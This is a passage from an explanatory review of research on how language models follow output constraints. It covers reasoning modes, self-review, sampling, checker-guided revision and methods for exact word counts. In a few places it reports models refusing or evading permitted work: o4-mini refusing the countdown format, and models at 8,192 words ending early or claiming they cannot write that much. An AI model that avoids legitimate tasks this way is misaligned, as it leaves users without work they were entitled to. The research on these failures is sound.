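The reasoning versions scored lower in all four comparisons, though by less than one point in three of them. On ComplexBench, Claude scored 0.8 points lower with its thinking mode on, compared with 2.8 points lower with a step-by-step prompt. The largest gap, 1.9 points between the DeepSeek models on IFEval, is hard to interpret because the comparison isn't fully controlled. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning models may have gone through extra stages of training.

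Results for other pairs differ even in direction. In MulDimIF, the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 3.5 points lower than the ordinary model, while the 70B version scored 3.5 points higher than its ordinary counterpart.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) show in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* how much training can affect compliance. They trained four small Qwen models on mathematics and measured compliance before and after. Qwen2.5-7B met every constraint in 16.0% of prompts before training, 7.9% after learning to imitate long solutions, and 10.5% after reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers). Adding a small reward for marking off the reasoning raised the reinforcement learning result to 14.5%, but it had little effect on the two models already specialized in mathematics. A pair of models may therefore differ in compliance because of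 a detail of their training, even if reasoning itself does no harm.

### Longer traces and lower compliance

The same paper introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematical problems with one to three output constraints each, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Qwen3-14B did best of the 23 reasoning models tested, but met every constraint in only 50.7% of prompts. The paper shows results by reasoning trace length for three models, and in all three, compliance fell steadily as the traces got longer.

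Difficult problems could cause both the long traces and the failures. Compliance was higher on the easiest set, primary-school problems, than on competition problems. The models' whole output was also limited to 16,384 tokens. A model that reached this limit while still reasoning would leave no answer to check, and this would mostly affect the longest traces.

To test the effect of length more directly, Fu and colleagues made a very small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. Constraint-level accuracy on the easiest problems fell steadily as the number of additions rose from two to eight. They also trained the model further with different limits on reply length. It fully complied with 19.1% of prompts after training with a limit of 1,000 tokens and 14.3% with a limit of 8,000, a difference of 20 prompts. Its average math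 accuracy was 28.7% with the shorter limit and 39.8% with the longer one.

They suggest that a long trace puts too much distance between the constraint and the answer, so the model pays less attention to the constraint. To shorten this distance, they added "Wait" at the end of the trace and then repeated the constraint. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Compliance improved even though the trace got longer, so length can't be the whole problem. The text just before the answer seems to matter more.

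MathIF has no condition with thinking off, so it can't show whether the models would comply more often without a trace. Trace length was also a poor predictor of compliance on IFEval. Senthil Kumar found that the correlation between the two was −0.10 for planning constraints, 0.02 for neutral ones and +0.18 for precision constraints. In MathIF, much of the trace has to deal with the mathematics. When a model writes a story, more of the trace can deal with the constraints, so IFEval and MulDimIF are better guides for the teacher.

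### Newer models

Results for models released in 2026 are more indirect. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) ran Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B in both modes on conversational benchmarks, which measure more than output constraints. Thinking raised the scores on most of them, but the models wrote 3.7 and 5.5 times as much text.

Larni and colleagues tested the same two models on the spelling of given text. When asked whether a string was a palindrome, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time with thinking off and 88.6% with it on. Thinking made almost no difference for Gemma on tasks where it already scored close to the maximum. Thinking can therefore still lower a recent model's accuracy on a simple check, though these tasks don't test whether a model can control its own writing.

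Researchers can no longer compare results with thinking on and off in some of the most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, though the model may answer easy requests directly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Researchers can still switch thinking off in Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

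Many models also have an effort setting meant to control how much they reason, but lowering it is a weak substitute for switching thinking off. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the setting changed the length of reasoning traces only modestly, and hardly changed it at all on arithmetic. More effort doesn't help with every task either. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared eight models on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. Higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort, similar to the mix of gains and losses on IFEval.

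### Whether to add a step-by-step prompt

Developers mostly advise against prescribing steps to models that already reason. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to o3, o4-mini and similar models that is now legacy documentation, says such prompts are unnecessary and can sometimes hinder performance. It recommends stating constraints explicitly and trying a prompt without examples first. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suggests describing the desired result and avoiding step-by-step guidance unless the exact process matters.

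Anthropic prefers a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" to a handwritten plan. It recommends step-by-step prompting only as a fallback when thinking is off, with the final answer in tags so a program can extract it. It also warns that some of its models may refuse to write out their reasoning. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* is more open to step-by-step prompting. It suggests starting with general instructions and adding explicit steps if the first attempt fails.

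The Anthropic and Google guides and OpenAI's older guide give no compliance figures to support this advice. Li and colleagues' results offer some support. Two of the models they tested had already been trained to reason, and a step-by-step prompt lowered the IFEval scores of both, by 5.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 3.1 for the 1.5B version. But the 7B model's scores in that study were unusually low even with a plain prompt, so technical problems may have distorted the comparison.

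With thinking on, the teacher can leave out the sentence about planning the story step by step and keep the exact length, the level and the two words. With thinking off, a prompt may still draw out some reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports that OpenAI recommends prompting for reasoning in GPT-5.1's mode without reasoning, but the sample prompt asks the model to plan before calling software tools, a different task from writing to a word count.

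## Checking, revising and choosing when to reason

Besides rewording the prompt, the teacher could have the model check its own story before returning it, or ask for several stories and keep one with 100 words. Because reasoning helps with some requests and hurts with others, deciding case by case whether the model should reason might also improve results. The table describes four such procedures. A call is one request to a model and its reply.

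| Procedure | Steps | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The model reasons and answers. It then receives the request, its reasoning and its answer, states whether the answer meets every constraint, and returns the same answer or a revised one. | 2 |
| Self-selection | The model reads the request and replies YES or NO to the question of whether reasoning would help. It then answers a step-by-step prompt or a plain one. | 2, the first with a one-word reply |
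| Classifier selection | A separately trained model reads the request and predicts whether reasoning would help. The main model then answers the step-by-step or the plain prompt. | 1, plus 1 to the classifier |
| Rejection sampling | The model answers the same request *n* times. A checker tests the answers, and the user keeps one that passes. | up to *n* |

Li and colleagues tested the first three as remedies for the losses they found with step-by-step prompting, and reported each remedy's gain over the step-by-step prompt. The plain prompt is a more useful comparison, because it takes one call and already scored higher than the step-by-step prompt in most models. For eight of the 13 models, the table shows the share of IFEval's constraints that each model met.

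| Model | Plain | Step by step | Self-review | Self-selection | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 87.6% | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 88.3% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 68.8% |
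| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | 34.9% | 45.7% | 47.5% |

### Self-review

Qwen2.5-7B gained the most from self-review, scoring 74.3%, compared with 57.7% with the step-by-step prompt and 63.6% with the plain prompt. Self-review beat the step-by-step prompt on ten of the 13 models but the plain prompt on only seven, and its mean score was 1.4 points below the plain prompt's. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker models are not good enough at criticizing their own answers. This fits Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 14 points lower than with the plain prompt, but the weakest model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, improved from 16.8% to 20.0%.

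The result for Qwen2.5-7B is also less impressive than it looks, because even the reviewed answers scored below the 80.6% that Qi and colleagues measured with a plain prompt. If technical problems lowered the original scores, the second call may have recovered some of the loss simply by producing a new answer under a new label. The model reviewed only step-by-step answers, so the experiment can't show what a review would add to the plain prompt.

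Self-review did worse on ComplexBench, whose instructions are longer and more complicated. Li and colleagues counted 10 of 14 models that scored even lower with self-review than with the step-by-step prompt. At least ten models also scored below their plain-prompt results, including DeepSeek-V3 (from 71.2% to 65.2%) and Llama 3.1 70B (from 66.8% to 61.9%).

One likely reason is that a revision can break constraints the first answer had met. Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, found that this often happened when the model regenerated a whole answer, and so had it change only the parts that had failed. Li and colleagues don't tell the model to limit its changes in this way. They ask it for a single yes or no covering all the constraints, followed by a complete final answer. Even if the model finds nothing to fix, it has to copy out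 its answer word for word and may make mistakes in doing so.

### Deciding whether to reason

Self-selection hardly helped on IFEval, where only DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than with the plain prompt, by 0.1 points. Three Llama models scored exactly the same as with the step-by-step prompt, presumably because they chose to reason on every request. Li and colleagues report that models chose to reason in most of the cases where it helped, but also in many where it didn't.

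Mixtral's 33.1% score with self-selection is probably the result of a technical error. Self-selection only chooses between two ways of answering, which scored 53.0% and 56.4%. If the two succeeded independently, both would meet the same constraint about 30% of the time (0.530 × 0.564 ≈ 0.299), so Mixtral would have had to pick the worse answer almost every time to score 33.1%.

On ComplexBench, self-selection brought most models back to within a percentage point of their plain-prompt scores. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored 36.2% with self-selection, 36.0% with the plain prompt and 26.0% with the step-by-step prompt, so it must have answered directly in most cases.

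Models are poor at predicting their own compliance, which may explain why they choose badly. Dong and colleagues asked two Qwen models to rate, from 0 to 9, how confident they were of following a prompt. They then compared pairs of prompts, one that the model had followed and one that it hadn't. The followed prompt had the higher rating in 55% of pairs for Qwen3-8B and 52% for Qwen2.5-7B, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier that used the models' internal values from before they began to answer scored 76% for both, so those values contain information about compliance that the ratings don't reflect.

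Li and colleagues' trained classifier takes only the text of the request as input. They compared each model's answers to the benchmark prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. A prompt was labelled 1 if the step-by-step answer met more constraints and 0 otherwise, so ties counted against reasoning. For each model, they trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half.

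The classifiers were the steadiest of the three remedies, but they mostly brought scores back to about the plain prompt's level. On IFEval, ten of the 13 models remained below the plain prompt's score, nine of them by less than 2.5 points. On ComplexBench, most models were within a point of it. A user could get the same result without training anything by never asking for step-by-step reasoning. The classifiers' validation accuracy of 75% to 92% doesn't show whether they learned more than this rule. In Senthil Kumar's tests of thinking mode, reasoning turned a failure into a pass in only 5% to 13% of prompts, so never reasoning would have been the right choice at least 87% of the time.

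Two scores differ more from those with the plain prompt. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.2 points and Llama 3 8B lost 5.5. The test half of IFEval contains only about 270 prompts. If the plain scores come from all 541, part of these differences may be due to which prompts ended up in the test half.

In Senthil Kumar's results, even a perfect selector that chose the better mode for every prompt would have raised Qwen3-14B's score only from 76.5% to 81.3%. Some of that gain is unattainable because many switches between pass and fail were unstable.

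### Sampling several answers

Rejection sampling doesn't require the model to judge anything. If each story passes the checker with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* stories passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 30%, three stories give a 66% chance and twelve give 99%, but with *p* at 5%, those chances fall to 14% and 46%. Sampling more stories doesn't help if the model always writes 120 words when the teacher asks for 100.

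Dong and colleagues found that sampling several answers could make up for a large difference in model size. Their strictest score counts a request only if the model obeys all ten slightly different versions of it. Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in their main comparison, scored 71.0% with one answer per version. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored higher than that with three answers per version, sampled at temperature 1 so that they varied. The gains levelled off at about 12 samples.

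However, Dong and colleagues counted a version as passed if at least one of its samples met IFEval's checks, which assumes a selector that always picks a compliant sample when there is one. Qwen3-4B also had three attempts for each one that Llama had. The result therefore shows how often a small model can produce a compliant answer, but not how often a user would find it.

The teacher can come close to this ideal for a word count and two required words, because a short program can test those requirements directly. The level is harder to test. If a classifier grades the stories and makes mistakes, picking the story with the best grade will favour those it graded too generously.

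To build the checker, Dong and colleagues suggest having a language model extract the requirements and then testing the output against them with Python code. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) automates more of this work. A language model writes Python checks, and the system searches for a small set whose combined result best matches labelled examples. The search improved the F1 score by up to 55.0 points over the model's first set of checks, so a checker written by a model needs testing on a few texts with known answers. Giving the finished checks to a model as a tool raised its accuracy by up to 17.0 points on tasks that included mathematics, coding and following instructions.

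### Why a word counter gives better feedback

A model that miscounts its words while writing, as Qwen3-1.7B did with its two poems, may well miscount them again when reviewing the text and approve it. A program counts the words correctly and can also send the model a correction, such as "The story has 108 words. Remove 8."

Park had models evaluate their own answers on most constraints but used a program for length, because preliminary tests had shown that models count long texts inaccurately. The program counted, and the model decided only whether the count fell within the required range. *IF-CRITIC* (2025), which trained a model to criticize other models' answers, likewise used rules to verify the training data on length.

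Finding the fault seems to be the main difficulty in other kinds of task too. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields such as law and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes/no questions. When the models revised their answers without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five turns and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which checklist items it had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%.

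This comparison overstates the benefit for output constraints. A failed checklist item can reveal part of the solution to a law question, whereas the teacher's prompt already states that the story needs 100 words. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers, so the feedback did not come from a program.

### Revision guided by a checker

The most direct evidence on exact length comes from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They gave 19 models 480 writing tasks that closely resemble the teacher's. Each required an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and three to five given words or phrases. After each failed draft, a program reported the current and required word counts, how many words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The model then revised, up to eight times. The table shows the share of tasks completed after the first draft and after one, two, four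 and eight revisions.

| Model | First draft | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 25.1% | 48.0% | 77.0% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 13.4% | 34.9% | 69.3% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 13.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
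| Qwen3-32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 7.1% | 9.6% |

No model met all the requirements in more than 7.3% of its first drafts, but two almost always succeeded within eight revisions. Repeated attempts alone can't explain this. Nine independent drafts with a 5.2% chance each would include a success at most 38% of the time, far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 99.6%. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives up to 16%, more than the 9.6% it achieved by revising. With a model like that, the teacher might do better to request new stories than to have one revised.

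Revising is partly a separate skill from writing a first draft. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B revised the same 240 drafts, all written by Qwen3-14B, Llama completed 84.6% of the tasks and Qwen 15.8%. In another test, Jiang and colleagues asked models to lengthen or shorten a text by a given number of words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90.1% of the time, while Qwen3-8B left the word count unchanged about half the time.

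The wording of the feedback also matters. On 60 of the tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 83.3% of the time with the original message and 65.0% with a more structured version. The three models in this test ranked in the same order with both messages.

Models that fail to reach an exact length often get stuck, returning a draft identical to an earlier one in 84.8% of unsuccessful attempts. Attempts that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far the draft was from its target. Jiang and colleagues removed the earlier drafts and feedback from 83 stuck attempts by Llama 3.1 8B, leaving only the task, the current draft and the latest report. The number that eventually succeeded rose from 9 to 18, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.06). For GLM-4 9B, it rose from 4 to 10 of 120. Starting a new conversation with the latest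 draft is worth trying when a model repeats itself, but most of these attempts still failed.

Looser length requirements take fewer model calls to meet. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Retkowski and Waibel (2025) had Llama 3 8B summarize video transcripts and counted a summary as compliant if its length was within a set margin of the target. They compared generating three summaries and keeping the one closest to the target length with revising a summary once if a program found its length wrong.

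| Target | One draft | Closest of three samples | One revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 79.7% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 100 words | 84.0% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 150 words | 55.6% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| 200 words | 26.8% | 53.1% | 57.0% |

One revision did about as well as three samples or better, with at most two model calls instead of three. Its advantage over sampling was larger when first drafts were rarely right. For a target of 100 tokens, which the model initially met 8.1% of the time, sampling raised compliance to 20.0% and revision raised it to 42.2%. Combining the methods by sampling several versions at each revision and keeping the closest raised compliance with a 200-word target to 87.8%.

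Feedback from a checker may also reduce the need for a reasoning model. In *Ask, Fail, Repeat*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) told models which requirements they had missed and let them answer again, for up to three turns in total. The reasoning models' initial lead shrank, and some non-reasoning models overtook them by the third turn. The test prompts were in Chinese and covered many kinds of constraint. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) also reports substantial gains from this kind of revision when models write code.

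The checker has to receive only the text that the constraint applies to, or its feedback will be wrong. If it includes "Here is your story" in the story's word count, the model will cut four words too many. Wang and colleagues had a language model write a short program to remove such extra text, rather than have the model copy out the part to be checked. This raised the accuracy of their evaluation from 78.7% to 98.4%.

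Repeated revision can also make the writing worse, which a word counter can't detect. Park warns of repetition, incoherent phrases and grammatical errors when revision aims only at compliance. Retkowski and Waibel found no such loss after one revision. GPT-4o rated the revised summaries better than the originals in 50.8% of comparisons, close to an even split. Jiang and colleagues checked that the required phrases were still present after up to eight revisions but did not measure the quality of the writing. The teacher should therefore still read the story once the word count is right.

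## Target length

Revising with a word counter can bring a story to exactly 100 words, though it often takes several model calls. Some prompts are designed to get the length right in a single reply, but their results vary widely between models and tasks, partly because of how language models write.

### Why length is hard to control

A language model writes one token at a time, and tokens don't correspond one to one with words. A common word such as "bridge" is usually one token, a rarer word may take two or three, and punctuation adds more, so even an exact token count would not give the number of words. The standard design of these models also doesn't include a word counter.

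Models also count words poorly when asked to do so directly. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, gave 11 models sentences of one to ten words and asked for the length of each. The models were almost always right for sentences of one or two words, but average accuracy was below 20% for ten-word sentences. The test may exaggerate the weakness, because the prompt used the word "tokens", and a model could reasonably have counted word pieces instead of words.

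Models also misreport the length of their own texts. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 26 models add a word count to what they wrote. Models typically wrote too much for short targets and reported too low a count, while for long targets they wrote too little and reported too high a count. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the target length even when its text had a different length.

Models carry some information about length in their internal values. *How Much is Left?* (2026) applied a linear predictor to these values in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to estimate how many tokens remained in a reply. On natural-language text, its error was 57% to 88% of a statistical baseline's. When the model wrote "Wait", the estimate rose by over 70 tokens on average. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scaling certain internal values makes a text longer or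 shorter without making it less informative. A rough estimate of remaining length could help a model write about 100 words, but it is too imprecise for exactly 100.

A model also has to plan for an exact length. If it must name the capital of France in exactly five words and starts with "The capital of France is", it has used all five before it reaches the answer. GPT-4o mini made this mistake in a test from *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). "Paris is the French capital" would have worked, but the model would have had to choose that structure at the first word, because it can't go back and shorten what it has already written. Similarly, the plot of the teacher's story has to reach its ending at the hundredth word.

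### Exactly, at most, at least and about

A model that misjudges length can still satisfy "at least 100 words" by aiming for 130, or "at most 100 words" by aiming for 70. "Exactly 100 words" allows no margin for error. Before a checker can test "about 100 words", someone has to define a range, such as 90 to 110.

Researchers often measure both whether a text meets its target length and how far off it is. The percentage deviation is the difference between the actual and requested number of words, divided by the requested number. A text of 26 words for a target of 20 is 30% off (6 ÷ 20), and one of 118 words for a target of 100 is 18% off (18 ÷ 100). The *mean absolute percentage deviation* is the average over all texts, which is 24% for these two. Deviations count as positive whether a text is too long or too short, so they don't cancel out.

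Both examples come from *Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025), and they also show that measured length depends heavily on how words are counted. The published counts match the printed texts only if each possessive, such as "Amazon's", counts as two words and each quotation mark counts as one. The summary listed at 118 words has 109 if words are counted by the spaces between them, which makes it only 9% off target. Another summary, listed at exactly 20 words, has 19.

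LIFEBench turns a text's deviation from its target length into a score from 0 to 100, which falls faster when the text is too short than when it is too long. For an exact target, a text 10% too short scores 61 and one 10% too long scores 82. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean 60% of the texts complied. The benchmark has 360 tasks in English and Chinese, each with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (or Chinese characters) and three kinds of limit. The table shows six of the 26 models.

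| LIFEBench length score | Exactly | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 57.6 | 97.2 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Every model did worst with exact targets, and only the top three in the table reached 60. Among task types, summaries of long documents had the lowest scores in 19 models, and creative writing had the highest in 14.

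Language models keep within even a narrow range of lengths much more reliably than they hit an exact number of words. Zhan and colleagues asked for short answers to 100 questions and counted every word in the reply. On average, six models complied 47% of the time when asked for exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and 89% of the time when asked for 8 to 12 words. If the teacher can accept 90 to 110 words, the prompt should give that range.

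Models can exceed an upper length limit when the rest of the prompt calls for a long text. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on military planning briefs. The prompt listed twelve topics to cover and required thorough, specific answers, but set a limit of 3,000 words and included a warning that any text beyond it would be discarded.

| Model | Average number of words | Briefs over 3,000 words |
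|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 0 of 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 10 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

Across all 20 models, 44% of the briefs were too long, although seven models never exceeded the limit. Claude Fable 5.1's average is misleadingly low because a content filter ended nine of its briefs early. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words without a limit. When given one, it stayed well below the limit, never writing more than 2,523 words even at high reasoning effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded the limit in every brief, whether reasoning effort was low, medium or high.

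### How the prompt states the number

Small differences in wording can change how closely a model keeps to a target length. In *BELLMAN*, Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow a requested length, because they wanted to shorten replies when servers are overloaded. Each model summarized 100 research papers ten times at every length from 100 to 1,000 words, in steps of 50. Larger models generally came closer to the target than smaller ones from the same family, and GPT-4o came closest overall.

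The team then tried three wordings on Gemma-3 27B. "Summarize in exactly N words" worked best, and adding "exactly" brought the summaries much closer to the target. Models also followed word limits better than token limits. However, the team compared models by their median lengths, which don't measure how many summaries have exactly the right length. The median could be 300 words even if nearly all the summaries were too long or too short.

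Zhan and colleagues did count exact matches. They kept the questions, targets and checker the same and changed only the sentence that states the length. The table gives the average for nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Wording | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
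| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

The third wording is clear and contains no negative, but it scored 18 points lower than the first. The position of the number may not be the only cause, because the two wordings also differ in length. In a separate check, five people judged six wordings, some of them negative. For each wording, at least 90% of their judgements were that it required exactly N words, so unclear instructions can't explain most of the differences between models' results.

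The effect of wording varied between models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.7% with the first wording, 35.7% with the third and 83.0% with the fourth. GPT-5.5, with reasoning off, scored almost the same with the first and third. "Write a story of exactly 100 words" is a sensible default, but the targets in this test were at most 12 words, and the effect on a 100-word story could be smaller or larger.

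### Writing with a countdown

Xie and Lee's solution is to make the model count in the visible text. They call the method one-shot because it needs only one reply, not because the prompt contains one example.

1. The user states the task and the length, then adds the counting rules, a correct example and some typical errors to avoid.
2. The model writes the target number as a marker, followed immediately by one word.
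3. It lowers the number by one, writes the next word, and continues in this way down to 1.
4. After the last word, it writes a zero marker and stops.
5. A program deletes the markers, which leaves the finished text.

The example in the prompt has a target of five words:

`<5>Hello, <4>world! <3>How's <2>everything? <1>Great. <0>`

The model only has to write 36 after 37, rather than count all the words it has written. The marker also shows how many words are left for the ending. Counting down in steps of ten would need fewer markers, but the model would again have to count the words between them.

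Xie and Lee tested 11 models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 produced exactly the right length.

| Test | Target lengths | Plain prompt | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text in English | 1 to 1,000 words | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| Free text in Chinese | 1 to 1,000 characters | 1.8% | 53.7% |
| News summaries | same as a reference summary | 72.3% | 96.4% |
| Mixed questions (MT-Bench-LI) | same as another model's answer | 9.7% | 74.9% |
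| LIFEBench, exact targets | 16 to 8,192 words or characters | 4.5% | 39.1% |

The paper's introduction describes compliance as nearly perfect, at 99%, but none of these results is that high. For MT-Bench-LI, the text reports 96.3%, while two of the paper's tables show 74.9%. Even so, the improvement over a plain prompt is very large. On LIFEBench, four of the seven models tested stayed above 60% for target lengths up to 256 words, which includes the teacher's story, and declined beyond that.

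Other models gained less consistently. With free text, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 0.7% to 86.8% in English but reached only 1.0% in Chinese. The reasoning model o4-mini rose from 41.6% to 51.2% in English and fell from 72.3% to 18.0% in Chinese. Xie and Lee found that o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers, possibly because the countdown looks like a request to reveal its reasoning.

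When the countdown fails, the output can miss the target length by a wide margin. On MT-Bench-LI, Qwen3-8B's exact matches rose from 2.3% to 40.6% with the countdown, but its average error grew from 23 words to 464. A user therefore still needs to count the words after deleting the markers.

The method can also make the text worse. Xie and Lee compared several ways of using GPT-4.1 on MT-Bench-LI, with o4-mini as the judge.

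| Method | Exact length | Average extra calls | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 9.7% | 0 | 4.84 |
| Countdown | 74.9% | 0 | 4.06 |
| Free draft, then countdown, in one reply | 66.9% | 0 | 5.33 |
| Repeated attempts in one conversation | 67.4% | 8.2 | 5.78 |

Writing a free draft first lowered compliance by 8 points but more than recovered the loss in quality. With the countdown, ratings fell for six of the ten models scored on both prompts and rose for the other four, o4-mini and the three Qwen3 models. Xie and Lee chose o4-mini as the judge partly because it counts words well. If it rewarded answers for having the right length, the countdown may have hurt the writing more than these ratings indicate.

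The countdown also makes replies longer. A 100-word story needs 101 markers, and a marker such as `<87>` is probably several tokens, so the reply may be several times as long as the story. The extra length matters little for one story but a lot for a report of several thousand words. None of the tests combined the countdown with a vocabulary level or required words, so it is unclear how well it would work for the teacher's whole request.

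### Numbering the words in a draft

Plan-and-Write also makes the model count visibly, but it keeps the numbers out of the final text. The model first writes a draft as a numbered list with one word per line. It then rewrites the same words as a paragraph between two tags, and a program extracts the paragraph. The result needs no cleaning, but the model can add or drop words as it copies them, a risk that deleting countdown markers avoids.

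Akinfaderin and colleagues compared this prompt with two plain prompts and with a planning prompt that asks for an outline, a draft, a gradual expansion and a careful word count. Six models each summarized a document five times at each of eight lengths, from 20 to 5,000 words. The table shows the mean absolute percentage deviation, using the better of the two plain prompts for each model.

| Model | Better plain prompt | Numbered words | Outline and expansion |
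|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13.0% | 29.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.1% | 22.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.6% | 15.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.1% | 8.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Mistral Large | 32.8% | 34.9% | 40.2% |

One of the two special prompts beat both plain prompts in four of the six models. But numbering the words did so in only three, and it more than doubled Claude 3 Haiku's deviation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved the most, by 5.3 percentage points (37.6% in relative terms). With 40 summaries per prompt, that is only about two standard errors, so even this result is borderline.

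Llama 3.1 70B did best with a plain prompt, with an average deviation of 0.027 (2.7%), or about three words in a 100-word text. In Jiang and colleagues' tasks, which also required certain words or phrases, the same model met every requirement in 2.3% of its first drafts. A model can therefore have a low deviation and still rarely comply when the target is exact.

All 960 summaries in the main experiment were of one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders. Repeating each request five times shows how much a model's summaries of this letter vary, but not whether the letter is typical. The experiment can show that numbering words sometimes helps, but not how much it would help with other documents. A different text might even change which prompt works best. How the program counted words adds further uncertainty. If words are counted by spaces, one pair of sample summaries with a target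 of 100 words is off by 9% and 6%, instead of the published 18% and 1%.

A smaller test on stories is closer to the teacher's task. Six models wrote about a boy who finds a magical book in his attic, and five did better with a plain request for an exact number of words than with the special prompt. In one model, the special prompt raised the deviation from 20.4% to 84.4%. However, this prompt asked for an outline and step-by-step plot development, and did not have the model number its words. This is another reason not to ask for a story plan, but it is little evidence about numbering.

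Akinfaderin and colleagues measured token use and running time on a seventh model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The special prompts used only 2% more tokens but took 57% longer. Token use averaged around 8,000, probably mostly from the letter itself, so growth in the output would have changed the total little. Despite the extra time, this model's deviation was 28.0%, almost the same as the 28.1% for the better plain prompt. A language model judged the summaries from the word-numbering prompt more relevant and complete than those from the plain prompts, so there was no sign of the loss in quality that Xie and Lee saw with the countdown.

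### Texts of several thousand words

Long targets cause a different failure, in which the model stops far too early. In LIFEBench, no model consistently scored above 40 for exact targets of 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, models avoided the task in more than 10% of cases on average, for example by ending the text early or claiming they couldn't write that much. Reasoning did not solve this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted and revised drafts in its reasoning trace, which helped somewhat with short texts but not with long ones.

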